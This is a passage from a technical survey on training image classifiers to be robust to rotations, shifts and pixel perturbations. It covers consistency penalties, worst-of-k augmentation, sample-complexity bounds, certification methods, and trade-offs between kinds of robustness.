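On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to training on random copies raised grid accuracy by 15 points, slightly more than replacing the random copy with the worst of ten. The penalty also takes much less computation because it requires no search. Using both added another four to six points. The penalty mattered even more on CIFAR-100, where worst-of-10 training on originals and copies reached 35.93% without a penalty and 49.30% with an l_2 penalty on the logits.

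With the KL penalty, it hardly mattered whether the classification loss was computed on the original image or the worst copy. Worst-of-10 training reached 77.34% on CIFAR-10 with the loss on the original and 77.47% with the loss on the worst copy. The worst copy is apparently most useful in the KL penalty, which trains the model to make similar predictions on both images.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, which somewhat inflates the accuracy of the penalised methods. But these methods beat the others over a wide range of λ, so the choice is unlikely to explain gains of this size. The penalised networks also did at least as well as specially designed ones. On CIFAR-10, a network built to handle quarter turns, shifts and reflections reached 71.64% after training with random rotations, while an ordinary network trained with random copies and the KL penalty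 reached 73.50%.

Transformations still need to preserve the label when training uses a penalty. If a crop of a car shows only a wheel, the penalty still pushes the network to give the crop and the full image similar outputs. If λ is very large, training fails in a different way, and the network gives nearly the same output for every image.

### When robustness costs no clean accuracy

Researchers have constructed problems in which every classifier robust to l_inf changes loses some clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml prove that robustness to transformations can avoid this trade-off. They sort images into transformation sets, each containing images that are small rotations or shifts of one another. Each image x belongs to exactly one set, which is its perturbation set U(x).

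Their first theorem states that any classifier with the lowest possible robust risk is invariant, meaning that it gives every image in a set the same output. All images in a set share the same perturbation set, so their worst-case losses are maxima over the same outputs. Replacing those outputs with the best one cannot raise the expected maximum. For an invariant classifier, the loss on an image equals the loss on its worst copy, so minimising the ordinary loss under a strict invariance requirement also minimises the robust risk. A consistency penalty is a softer version of that requirement.

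The second theorem adds the condition that the label has the same distribution for every member of a set. An output that is best for one member is then best for all of them, so requiring a single output does not increase the lowest achievable loss, and the classifier with the lowest robust risk also has the lowest clean loss. Conversely, if the data contain every member of each set and different outputs always have different losses, any classifier with the lowest clean loss must be invariant. With unlimited data of that kind, ordinary training would produce a robust classifier without searching for the worst change.

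Norm balls violate the premise because they overlap. Suppose images are points on a line, with a cat at 0, a dog at 1 and a ball of radius ε = 0.6 around each. A boundary at 0.5 classifies both images correctly, but the point 0.5 lies in both balls, so no classifier can be right everywhere in both. Also, x may be more than ε from x'' even if both are within ε of x'. One therefore cannot sort images into separate groups where each group is the ball around every one of its members.

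*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) proves that any perturbation set can be generated by some collection of functions, and that any collection of functions defines a perturbation set. The conflict therefore does not come from describing one set by transformations and the other by distance. Pixel distance can also produce separate groups, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Voronoi cells, although the images in a cell are not guaranteed to share a label.

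Augmentation sets used in practice only approximate the theorem's sets. If a photograph is tilted by 20 degrees, searching up to 30 degrees either way covers tilts from −10 to 50, while the same search from an upright copy covers −30 to 30. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml handle this by searching a range wide enough to reach every member of the true set from any other. If natural tilts run from −15 to 15 degrees, the search has to cover 30 degrees in both directions. Training then minimises an upper bound on the robust risk, and some of the copies lie outside the natural range.

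The theorem also assumes that each stored image corresponds to one continuous picture, so that transforming it loses no information. In practice, rotations blur pixels and cut off corners. Crops lose much more information, and some, such as a crop showing only a car's wheel, belong to two sets with different labels.

SVHN fits the conditions fairly well, because house numbers appear at many angles in photographs and a digit tilted by up to 30 degrees is still the same digit. Clean accuracy rose from 95.48% with standard training to 96.03% with worst-of-10 and 96.13% with the KL penalty added. Random augmentation without a penalty lowered it to 93.97%, so the benefit depended on the loss as well as the data.

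On CIFAR-10, the most robust network in the table lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any invariant function. CIFAR-10 probably contains few strongly tilted cars or ships, so the network uses part of its capacity on pictures that are rare in the clean test set. But worst-case training need not lower clean accuracy on photographs. Training on both originals and worst copies raised it from 92.11% to 93.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.23% to 73.03% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy stayed within about three points of training on worst copies alone.

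### A weak attack that trains well

Spatial PGD follows the gradient with respect to the angle and the two shifts. It is a poor attack because it often stops at a low local maximum, but Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml obtained their best results by training on its output. The table compares it with worst-of-10 as the search method during training, using grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Loss | Worst-of-10 | Spatial PGD |
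|---|---|---|
| Worst copy only | 71.17 | 69.74 |
| Original and worst copy | 68.14 | 64.26 |
| Worst copy, l_2 penalty on logits | 75.90 | 77.80 |
| Original, KL penalty | 77.34 | 78.89 |

Gradient search was better only with a penalty. Without one, random draws were better by one to four points.

As with random draws, a missed failure matters less in training than in a test, because each pass starts from a new random angle and shift. The search only has to find copies that are more useful for training than random ones, and five gradient steps seem to be enough. Training on the copies found this way gave 69.74%, compared with 58.29% for random copies.

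It is less clear why the penalty reverses the order. It may make the loss vary more smoothly with the angle, so that the gradient points more reliably towards bad copies. Two observations fit this explanation. When networks were trained on originals and copies together, the gap between accuracy under spatial PGD and grid accuracy was 25 points without a penalty and 10 with one. In a plot of 100 test images, the angles at which networks failed were also less scattered after training with a penalty. Neither observation isolates the cause, and a gap of 10 points is still too large for spatial PGD to serve as the final test.

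### Training only at the extremes

A trainer can avoid searching for the worst change by using only the two ends of a range. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, call these ends vertices. For rotations from 0 to 60 degrees, the trainer gives the network the original image and a copy rotated by 60 degrees, and penalizes the difference between the two outputs.

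The paper supports the method by bounding the robust risk. The risk is at most the average training error at the two ends of the transformation range, plus the distance between the network's outputs there, plus a term that shrinks as the number of images grows. The bound assumes that no two transformations in the range produce outputs farther apart, over the whole dataset, than the two ends do. This depends on the network as well as the transformations, so one cannot verify it by looking at the images. The bound also assumes that the network's output for the true label is at least 1 on every transformed copy. Since the paper defines outputs as probabilities, the network would have to assign probability 1 to the true label every time, so the bound helps to motivate the method but does not guarantee anything about a real network.

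An earlier version of the work, *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, gives results at intermediate angles. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The last two methods search five angles: 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees.

| Training | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotated copies | 83.6 | 69.4 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 25.8 |
| Both ends | 81.2 | 69.3 | 59.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 |
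| Both ends, penalty | 84.9 | 79.0 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| Worst of five angles | 74.7 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| Worst of five angles, penalty | 87.1 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

A network trained at both ends of the rotation range without a penalty is nearly 20 points less accurate at 30 degrees than at 60, so doing well at the extremes does not ensure doing well in between. The penalty removes most of that difference, but training on the whole list of rotations does better still. Training on the maximum alone lowered accuracy on upright pictures below that of standard training. The penalty reversed this, perhaps because it includes the original picture in every update.

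The same source compares these losses on lists of transformations short enough for the worst-case step to try every member and find the exact maximum. The contrast list contains the original image, copies with its brightness values halved and quartered, and negatives of all three. The table shows the percentage of test images that a network classified correctly under every transformation in the list. The CIFAR-10 networks lacked several standard aids to accuracy, so their figures are low overall.

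| Training | MNIST, rotation | MNIST, contrast | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changed copies | 28.9 | 26.0 | 8.7 | 20.8 |
| Both ends | 93.6 | 95.4 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| Both ends, penalty | 95.3 | 97.4 | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| Maximum | 94.0 | 80.8 | 60.1 | 67.1 |
| Maximum, penalty | 98.8 | 98.9 | 64.9 | 63.3 |

The maximum with a penalty is best in three of the four columns. The maximum alone is erratic. On MNIST contrast changes, it did almost 15 points worse than training at both ends, and clean accuracy fell to 84%.

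CIFAR-10 contrast is the exception. The worst-case step kept selecting the quarter-strength pictures, which are hard to recognise, and picked the half-strength ones only 10% to 15% of the time. With rotations, it selected every member of the list about equally often. If one transformation is much harder than the others, taking the maximum can in effect reduce the list to that transformation.

Wang and colleagues also compared six penalties, training at the two ends only. On CIFAR-10, penalizing the squared l_2 distance between logits raised accuracy under the worst transformation from 76.5% to 79.4% for texture changes, from 49.0% to 51.1% for rotations and from 77.7% to 83.4% for contrast changes. Clean accuracy fell by about four points in the texture test and three in the rotation test, but rose by nearly two in the contrast test. The l_1 distance did almost as well. Penalties on the final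 probabilities worked much worse than penalties on logits.

KL divergence did worse than squared l_2 in all three of these tests, whereas Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml usually found it better. The two groups used different transformations and chose the copy differently, so neither ranking is likely to be general. In one MNIST test, KL averaged 68.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 41 points, about what two successful runs and one complete failure would produce. Squared l_2 had no such failure and may be the safer default.

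Wang and colleagues recommend the penalty partly because it improves an invariance score. To compute the score, they pool the transformed copies of all test images in a class, find each picture's nearest neighbours by network output, and count how many are copies of the same original. On MNIST rotations, the penalty raised this score from 58.3% to 65.4%, while worst-case accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 95.1%. But a network can label images correctly without scoring highly. If it gave every picture of a 7 exactly the same output, it would be perfectly invariant, yet it would score poorly because copies of one 7 would be no closer to each other than to copies of any other 7.

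### Between the average and the maximum

Some objectives give high-loss copies extra weight without ignoring the others. Rice and colleagues (2021) raise each loss to a power q, average the results, and take the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. For network A's four copies, the result is 0.65 with q = 1, 1.15 with q = 2 and 2.00 with q = 10, compared with a maximum of 2.30.

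A soft maximum has a similar effect. It is (1/t) times the logarithm of the average of e^(t × loss), so each copy influences the weight update in proportion to e^(t × loss). With t = 1, network A's fourth copy has 75% of the influence, compared with 25% under the average and 100% under the maximum. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that the gradient becomes unstable when t is large. It also finds no clear relation between the value of q or t and the robustness of the resulting network, which makes both hard to choose.

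*Probabilistically Robust Learning* proposes requiring robustness to most changes instead of all. The user picks a share ρ (rho), and the objective is the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most that share of the perturbation set. On a grid of 775 copies with ρ = 2%, this ignores the 15 worst. A few copies with wrong labels would then do no harm, but an attacker who can search the grid would choose from the same 15. This quantile is hard to minimise directly, so the training algorithm minimises an upper bound, the average loss over the worst share ρ. That average includes the ignored copies at full weight, so the practical version gives less protection against wrong labels than the original objective would.

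Later work measures success by probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random change from the set leaves the answer correct. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods for this goal, notes that adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), training on random small pixel changes improves probabilistic robustness but leaves worst-case robustness near zero. The paper's method searches for damaging changes with Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise, and trains on an objective derived from a proved lower bound on probabilistic robustness.

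Random training does far better on rotations and shifts, where it reached 58% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10. The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random step typically changes a linear loss by about 1/55 as much as the worst step of the same length, so random draws almost never resemble the worst case. Rotations and shifts together have only three parameters, so over many training passes random draws come close to nearly every combination.

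## What a finite set makes provable

A short list of copies keeps the computation needed for training low and also helps with proofs. A list has only a modest advantage over a norm ball on the theoretical question of how many images a trainer needs before robustness on the training set carries over to new images. The advantage is large when verifying that a trained network withstands every allowed change to a given image, because a computer can try every copy.

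### How many images are enough

H is the class of classifiers that training can return, for example all networks of one design with any weights. H shatters a group of pictures if it contains a classifier for every way of giving them yes-or-no labels. The VC dimension of H, written VC(H), is the size of the largest group that H shatters. Classifiers that label every number above some threshold "yes" and all others "no" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but cannot label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". Classifiers with straight-line boundaries in the plane have VC dimension 3.

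In ordinary learning, on the order of (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε² training images are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the classifier in H with the fewest training errors has an error on new images within ε of the lowest in H. In these bounds, ε is a gap in error, not the radius of a ball.

Uriel Feige, Yishay Mansour and Robert Schapire (2015) studied an adversary that can choose from at most k versions of each image. They described learning as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a classifier and the adversary picks a version of each image. Their sample size is of order log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴, where |H| is the number of classifiers the learner can choose from, so it is useful only for finite classes. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022) extends the result to infinite classes and replaces ε⁴ with ε², so halving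 ε requires four times as many images instead of sixteen.

The 2019 conference version of their work gives a sample size of order

( k log k × VC(H) + log(1/δ) ) / ε².

The journal version has a larger main term, k × VC(H) × log^(3/2+α)(k × VC(H)) for any α above zero. With 775 copies and a VC dimension of one million, it is about 14 times the earlier term, ignoring constants. Attias and Kontorovich (2024), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, report a mistake in one of the 2019 version's proofs, for real-valued functions. They prove a slightly weaker replacement and conjecture that a bound of the original form still holds for the maximum.

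A counting argument gives a much smaller number when training returns a single classifier. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label N ≥ d pictures in at most (eN/d)^d ways. With m images and k copies of each, N is mk. The labels on these copies determine for which images the classifier withstands every change, so there are at most (emk/d)^d patterns of success and failure. Shattering m images takes 2^m patterns, which is more than this bound allows once m exceeds some multiple of d log k. The factor of k log k therefore shrinks to log k, or from about 5,200 to 6.7 for 775 copies. The larger factor seems to come from a more general analysis, which takes the maximum of k functions from k separate classes, whereas here one classifier labels all k copies.

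For a finite class H of classifiers, the bound on the number of training images needed does not depend on the size of the perturbation set. A fixed classifier either classifies every member of U(x) correctly or gets at least one wrong, so its robust error is the average of a yes-or-no outcome over images, just like ordinary error. The usual bound of order log(|H|/δ)/ε² therefore applies, even for norm balls. Networks with 32-bit weights form a finite class. The bound assumes that the trainer can find the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training images, but with a norm ball nobody can compute that error exactly for a large network.

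Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in 2019 that, with arbitrary perturbation sets, there are infinite classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A proper learner must output a member of H. An improper learner, which may for example take a vote among several members of H, succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, although their bound on the number of images it needs can grow exponentially with VC(H). When each image has at most k copies, the counting argument rules out this failure, so a proper learner is enough.

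These formulas show that the number of images required need not grow in proportion to k, but they don't predict how many a real network needs. The VC dimension of a network is typically at least of the order of its number of weights. With 25 million weights and ε = 0.1, even the ordinary bound requires billions of images, while ImageNet has little more than a million.

### One change per image or one for all

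The adversary so far sees each image and then picks the copy that does the most harm. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, study a weaker adversary, who picks one transformation from a collection 𝒯 and applies it to all images. The maximum moves outside the average:

- **One change per image:** E[ max over T in 𝒯 of error(f(T(x)), y) ]
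- **One change for all images:** max over T in 𝒯 of E[ error(f(T(x)), y) ]

Here the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The second quantity is never larger than the first and can be far smaller. Suppose a network misclassifies each image at exactly one of 775 settings, and each setting causes the error for an equal share of the images. An adversary who can choose a different setting for each image always succeeds, while one who must use the same setting for every image succeeds on about 0.13% of them.

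Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with random augmentation, had an error rate of about 9% under a random rotation and shift, and 41% when the attacker searched the grid afresh for each image. The error rate under the single worst setting, applied to every image, lies roughly between these two figures. A bound on that rate suits a camera mounted at an angle, or an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that an attacker designs before seeing the scene. It gives little protection against someone who tries every version of one photograph.

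Montasser and colleagues treat "transform the image, then classify it" as a single classifier. The class of all such classifiers is H∘𝒯, and a sample of order (VC(H∘𝒯) + log(1/δ))/ε² suffices. For a finite collection, VC(H∘𝒯) is at most of order VC(H) + log |𝒯|, where |𝒯| is the number of transformations. The table compares the main terms for k = 775, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants.

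| Adversary | Main term | With 775 transformations |
|---|---|---|
| None | VC(H) | VC(H) |
| One change for all images | VC(H) + log k | VC(H) + 6.7 |
| One change per image, by counting | VC(H) × log k | 6.7 × VC(H) |
| One change per image, 2019 bound | VC(H) × k log k | 5,200 × VC(H) |

The weaker adversary adds almost nothing to the number of images needed. This depends on knowing the transformations in advance, because a program can then make all 775 versions from one photograph. If someone had to collect separate photographs under each of k conditions, the number needed would grow in proportion to k.

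Although the bound for a finite collection grows with the logarithm of its size, even an infinite collection of linear transformations need not raise the VC dimension. A transformation is linear if every new pixel value is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones, as with shifts, masks, blurs and rotations with interpolation. Suppose the first layer of every network in H multiplies the image by a matrix W, which can be any matrix of the right size. Transforming the image by a matrix T and then multiplying by W is the same as multiplying by the single matrix WT, which the first layer could have used instead of W. So H∘𝒯 contains no classifier that H lacks, and its VC dimension is no higher than H's.

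Montasser and colleagues count convolutional networks among the cases covered. But their proof assumes the first layer can have any weights, while a convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere. Rotating an image and then applying such a filter is generally not the same as applying another filter of that form, so for these networks the argument gives only the VC dimension of a larger class with an unrestricted first layer. The argument also applies only when the adversary chooses one transformation for all images, and it gives no method of finding the worst of infinitely many transformations.

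### Robustness from ordinary training runs

Theorists often assume an empirical-risk-minimisation (ERM) oracle, a routine that takes any list of labelled pictures and returns a member of H with the fewest errors on that list. Gradient training of a neural network only approximates such a routine, but the assumption lets theorists ask how many ordinary training runs it takes to obtain a robust classifier.

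If some classifier in H is right on every transformed copy of every image, the trainer can add all the copies to the data and call the oracle just once. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 775 transformations, that means 38.75 million copies. Boosting can instead split the work into several calls on much smaller samples, with the number of calls growing logarithmically with the number of copies.

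When no member of H fits every copy, one run on all the copies minimises the average error over the transformations and can leave the worst one high. Suppose classifier A has errors of 0%, 0% and 30% on three transformations, and classifier B has 12% on each. The oracle returns A, whose average is 10%, although B has the lower maximum. Montasser and colleagues solve this by playing the game in rounds:

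1. Give all transformations equal weight.
2. Draw training images and transformations, choosing each transformation in proportion to its weight, and call the oracle on the result.
3. Measure the new classifier's error under each transformation, and raise the weights of those with high error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 8 ln |𝒯| / ε² rounds, and keep every classifier.

In the example, the oracle switches from A to B once the third transformation has more than 40% of the weight. For a classifier drawn at random from all the rounds, the expected error under each transformation is guaranteed to be at most ε above the lowest worst-case error in H. A majority vote would give a fixed answer for each image, but the general bound on its error is twice as large, because the vote can be wrong only when at least half the classifiers are wrong.

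For 775 transformations and ε = 0.1, the number of rounds is 8 × 6.65 / 0.01, or about 5,300 complete trainings. Wong and colleagues' fast training took six minutes on CIFAR-10. At that speed, all the rounds would take about three weeks on one graphics card, for a guarantee that is loose by ten percentage points. Reducing ε to 0.05 raises the number of rounds to about 21,300, while doubling the number of transformations at ε = 0.1 adds only about 550. Montasser and colleagues tested a simpler heuristic on Boolean functions and did not run the algorithm on photographs.

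The procedure is similar when the adversary chooses a change for each image separately. Feige, Mansour and Schapire's algorithm also combines repeated oracle calls with an adversary that learns from earlier rounds. Each image now needs its own set of weights, so CIFAR-10 needs 38.75 million weights instead of 775, but the number of rounds still grows only with log k. In 2020 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro gave a reduction that works with any ordinary learner for H when some member of H withstands every change. The number of calls to the learner depends on the logarithm of the number of allowed changes per image, and they proved that this dependence is unavoidable.

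The logarithm of a set's size grows much more slowly than the size itself. The 8-bit images in an l_inf ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image number up to about 10^3,780, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 8,700. An algorithm that stores a weight for every perturbed copy, or tries every copy, still cannot run on a set this large.

With an infinite set of transformations, access to an oracle may not help at all. Montasser and colleagues give the example of a single number, 5, labeled "no", and transformations that add 1, 2, 3 and so on. The oracle receives only finitely many of the results, so it may return a threshold just above the largest of them, which fits all the data it received but is wrong on every larger number.

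If every classifier in H does badly on one transformation in a finite list, the worst-case error may not distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. Suppose one classifier has 1% error on two transformations and 49% on a third, and no member of H does better on any of them. Another has 49% on all three. Both have a worst case of 49%, so minimizing the maximum error may return either. Montasser and colleagues offer two remedies. One seeks low error on as many transformations as possible. The other subtracts from each error the lowest error H can achieve on that transformation, which leaves the first classifier with a maximum of 0 and the second with 48 percentage points. Both remedies are sensible when the third transformation has destroyed the label. But if the label is still legible and H is too limited to recover it, an attacker can use that transformation to cause errors.

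### When plain augmentation falls short

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, ask whether adding every transformed copy to the data makes the best use of known invariances. They measure success only by error on natural images. Most of their results assume that the transformations form a group, which means that any two can be combined and any one can be undone, as with rotations through a full circle.

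Augmentation helps if some classifier in H fits all the natural images and their copies. For example, rotating k upright pictures in steps of ten degrees gives 36k images. A flexible class can label all of these independently, so its VC dimension on them is 36k. With augmentation, the label of one picture fixes the labels of all 36 of its rotations, and the relevant dimension falls to k.

Augmentation can still need far more data than necessary. In one construction by Shao and colleagues, there are 2d points, each with a mirror image. Every classifier in H labels exactly d of the points "yes" and labels the other d and all the mirror images "no". Any point labeled "yes" therefore has a mirror image labeled "no", so if the true labels are invariant and H fits them, every natural example must be a "no". A learner that uses this fact needs no data. Augmentation has to return a member of H, which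 after few examples may label many natural examples "yes". Shao and colleagues' optimal method avoids this by also considering the transformed versions of each test image, but it builds a separate prediction function for every test image, which would be hard to do with a neural network.

Augmentation can do harm if H can fit the natural images but not the augmented ones. Suppose the task is to tell land birds from waterbirds, and land birds are always photographed on land and waterbirds on water. H contains only two classifiers, which use nothing but the background and give opposite answers. One natural photograph is enough to identify the correct classifier. But if we add a copy of each photograph with the background swapped and the label unchanged, each classifier is right on exactly half of the augmented data, so there is no reason to prefer either on that data. Shao and colleagues prove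 that in such cases a good method has to keep track of which images are original.

Neither classifier in this example is robust. Swapping the background reverses both classifiers' predictions, so neither can classify both versions of a photograph correctly. Clean accuracy suffers because H cannot represent the bird itself. A large network can, so such an extreme failure is unlikely, although limited capacity may cause a milder one.

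### Checking a trained network

Verifying robustness to a finite set of k augmentations takes k forward passes per image. If the network labels all k copies correctly, it is robust to that set on that image, and no attack limited to those copies can succeed. The proof covers the copies exactly as the program made them, including the interpolation and the filling of empty corners.

The result also carries over to new images from the same source. If a tester runs every augmented copy of 10,000 test images through a network that nobody tuned on them, the measured robust accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. The margin doesn't depend on the network's VC dimension, because the network is fixed before the test. An attack on a norm ball gives no comparable two-sided estimate, because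 it may miss failures on any number of images.

Checking a norm ball exactly is much harder. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear: its outputs are linear in the pixels as long as no unit switches on or off. If n units can switch within the ball, an exact check may have to examine up to 2^n combinations of on and off units. De Palma and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that finding the exact worst case for piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem in time polynomial in the size of the network.

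Verifiers therefore usually compute a bound instead. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the lowest and highest value of every pixel and works out, layer by layer, the range that each unit's output might cover. If the true class's score minus every other score is positive throughout its range, the network is certifiably robust on that image. The ranges are often too wide because IBP doesn't track how units depend on each other. For example, if two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units both compute the first pixel minus the second, each unit ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The difference between the units is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. More computationally intensive verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately.

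A loss based on interval bound propagation (IBP) is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while an attack gives a lower bound. Certified training minimises the upper bound or a mixture of the two, so that the ranges IBP computes stay narrow enough for a proof. This usually lowers accuracy, and De Palma and colleagues describe a wide gap between the best certified robustness and the best robustness measured by attacks. Most researchers still report robustness measured by attacks, because verifiers are loose and scale poorly to large networks.

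### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Gong and colleagues used to test MaxUp, avoids analysing the network's layers. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image with an l_2 size below

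σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof looks for the classifier that loses votes fastest as the image moves. This turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to the change δ, and its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ||δ||_2/σ), which reaches one half exactly at the stated radius. With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32.

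The program estimates p from a sample because it cannot classify every noisy copy. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.95. One image takes 100,000 forward passes, compared with 775 for the grid, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. A radius of 0.95 also does not cover the usual l_inf ball on CIFAR-10, because the ball's corners lie 1.74 from its centre. Still, the method can certify a useful share of images at small radii, as it did for the networks trained with MaxUp.

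One can also replace the noise with changes that keep the label. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a radar image of a vehicle to generate ten views of it from other angles, then combine the classifier's predictions on those views by vote. Under a PGD attack that reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, the vote was right on 94.18% of images. That figure is for one attack and comes without a certified radius. The Gaussian proof does not apply here because it requires knowing exactly how the distribution of noisy copies shifts when an attacker changes the image, and a generator can respond unpredictably to a small change.

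### Between the points of a grid

Checking every point on a grid does not prove robustness at the settings between those points. The finer grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts exposed some failures that the 775-point grid had missed, but it also leaves the settings between its points unchecked.

Smoothing can cover a continuous range of transformations if it adds noise to the transformation's parameter, such as the distance of a shift, instead of to the pixels. The program classifies many copies of the image, each shifted by a random distance, and returns the most common label. If shifting by a and then by b is the same as shifting by a + b, the Gaussian proof works unchanged, with the radius measured in pixels of shift. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels and 90% of the votes for the winning label, no shift below 2.56 pixels changes the result. Real shifts push content out of the frame,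 and two rotations in a row interpolate twice, so neither transformation adds exactly. A valid certificate has to allow for that error.

Another method combines the list with norm balls. The verifier certifies an l_2 ball around every copy on the grid, then proves that each intermediate picture lies inside one of the balls. Pictures with sharp edges need a very fine grid. An example is the white line one pixel wide on a black CIFAR-10 image, with interpolation dividing its brightness between two columns when it sits between pixels. Shifting the line by a fraction t of a pixel changes the image by an l_2 distance of up to 13.9 × t. A ball of radius 0.95 covers shifts of about 0.07 pixels either way, so a range from −3 to 3 pixels takes 44 balls, compared with the five positions in Engstrom and colleagues' grid. At 100,000 passes per ball, one image takes 4.4 million passes for horizontal shifts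 alone. Smoother pictures change less from one position to the next and need fewer balls, but vertical shifts and rotations multiply the number.

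## Effects on resistance to adversarial attacks

A classifier that passes a check on every member of an augmentation set can still fail on images outside the set, which attackers can use. In experiments, training on one perturbation set protects a network well against attacks from that set and somewhat against similar attacks. It gives little or no protection against very different attacks, whether the training set of perturbations is a norm ball or a set of transformations.

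### Training on one set, attacking from another

Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), trained CIFAR-10 networks on an l_inf ball of radius 4/255, on rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels, and on both together. They then attacked 1,000 test images with gradient methods inside the ball and with a full search over rotations and shifts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

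| Training | Clean | l_inf attack | Rotations and shifts | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| l_inf ball | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Both, average of the two losses | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| Both, higher of the two losses | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

Training against rotations and shifts left the network with no resistance to l_inf perturbations, even at half the usual radius. Training on the l_inf ball raised accuracy under rotations and shifts by only three percentage points, which is consistent with the 6.02% grid accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' l_inf-trained network.

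Protection also transfers unevenly between norm balls. The l_1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, so an l_1 limit allows a few large changes. A network trained on an l_1 ball classified 66.2% of images correctly under l_1 attack and 53.4% under l_inf attack. The network trained on the l_inf ball classified only 16.4% correctly under l_1 attack.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

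Tramèr and Boneh analyse a simple problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. Each example has one strong feature, x_0, whose value is close to y, and d weak features, each equal to y × η plus noise of standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. With 3,072 weak features and α = 3, η is only 0.054, yet the sign of the weak features' sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An l_inf change of 2η, here 0.11, can push every weak feature towards the wrong label, and their sum then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects x_0, so a classifier that resists l_inf attacks has to rely on x_0. A rotation or shift leaves the weak features statistically unchanged but moves x_0 to one of N positions (N = 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction), where the classifier cannot tell it from the other features. A classifier that resists such attacks therefore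 has to rely on the weak features.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in this problem the average of the two error rates is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. For large N, no classifier does much better on average against the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer. Photographs contain many more kinds of evidence, and the combined networks in the table show that a network can learn to resist both attacks. The theorem shows how a conflict can arise, but not how severe it is for real images.

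### Training on several sets at once

With two perturbation sets U_1(x) and U_2(x), the trainer can run a separate worst-case step on each and minimise either the average or the maximum of the two losses. Minimising the maximum is ordinary robust training over the union of the two sets. The computation grows in proportion to the number of sets.

The best combined network classified 65.7% of images correctly under both attacks. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could match both specialised networks and reach up to 71.0%. Both combined networks classified all their training images correctly under attack, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. On MNIST, the best result was 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%.

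Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attack that mixes the two kinds of change, using a share β of the allowed rotation and shift and a share 1 − β of the allowed pixel change. The mixed attack lowered the combined network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

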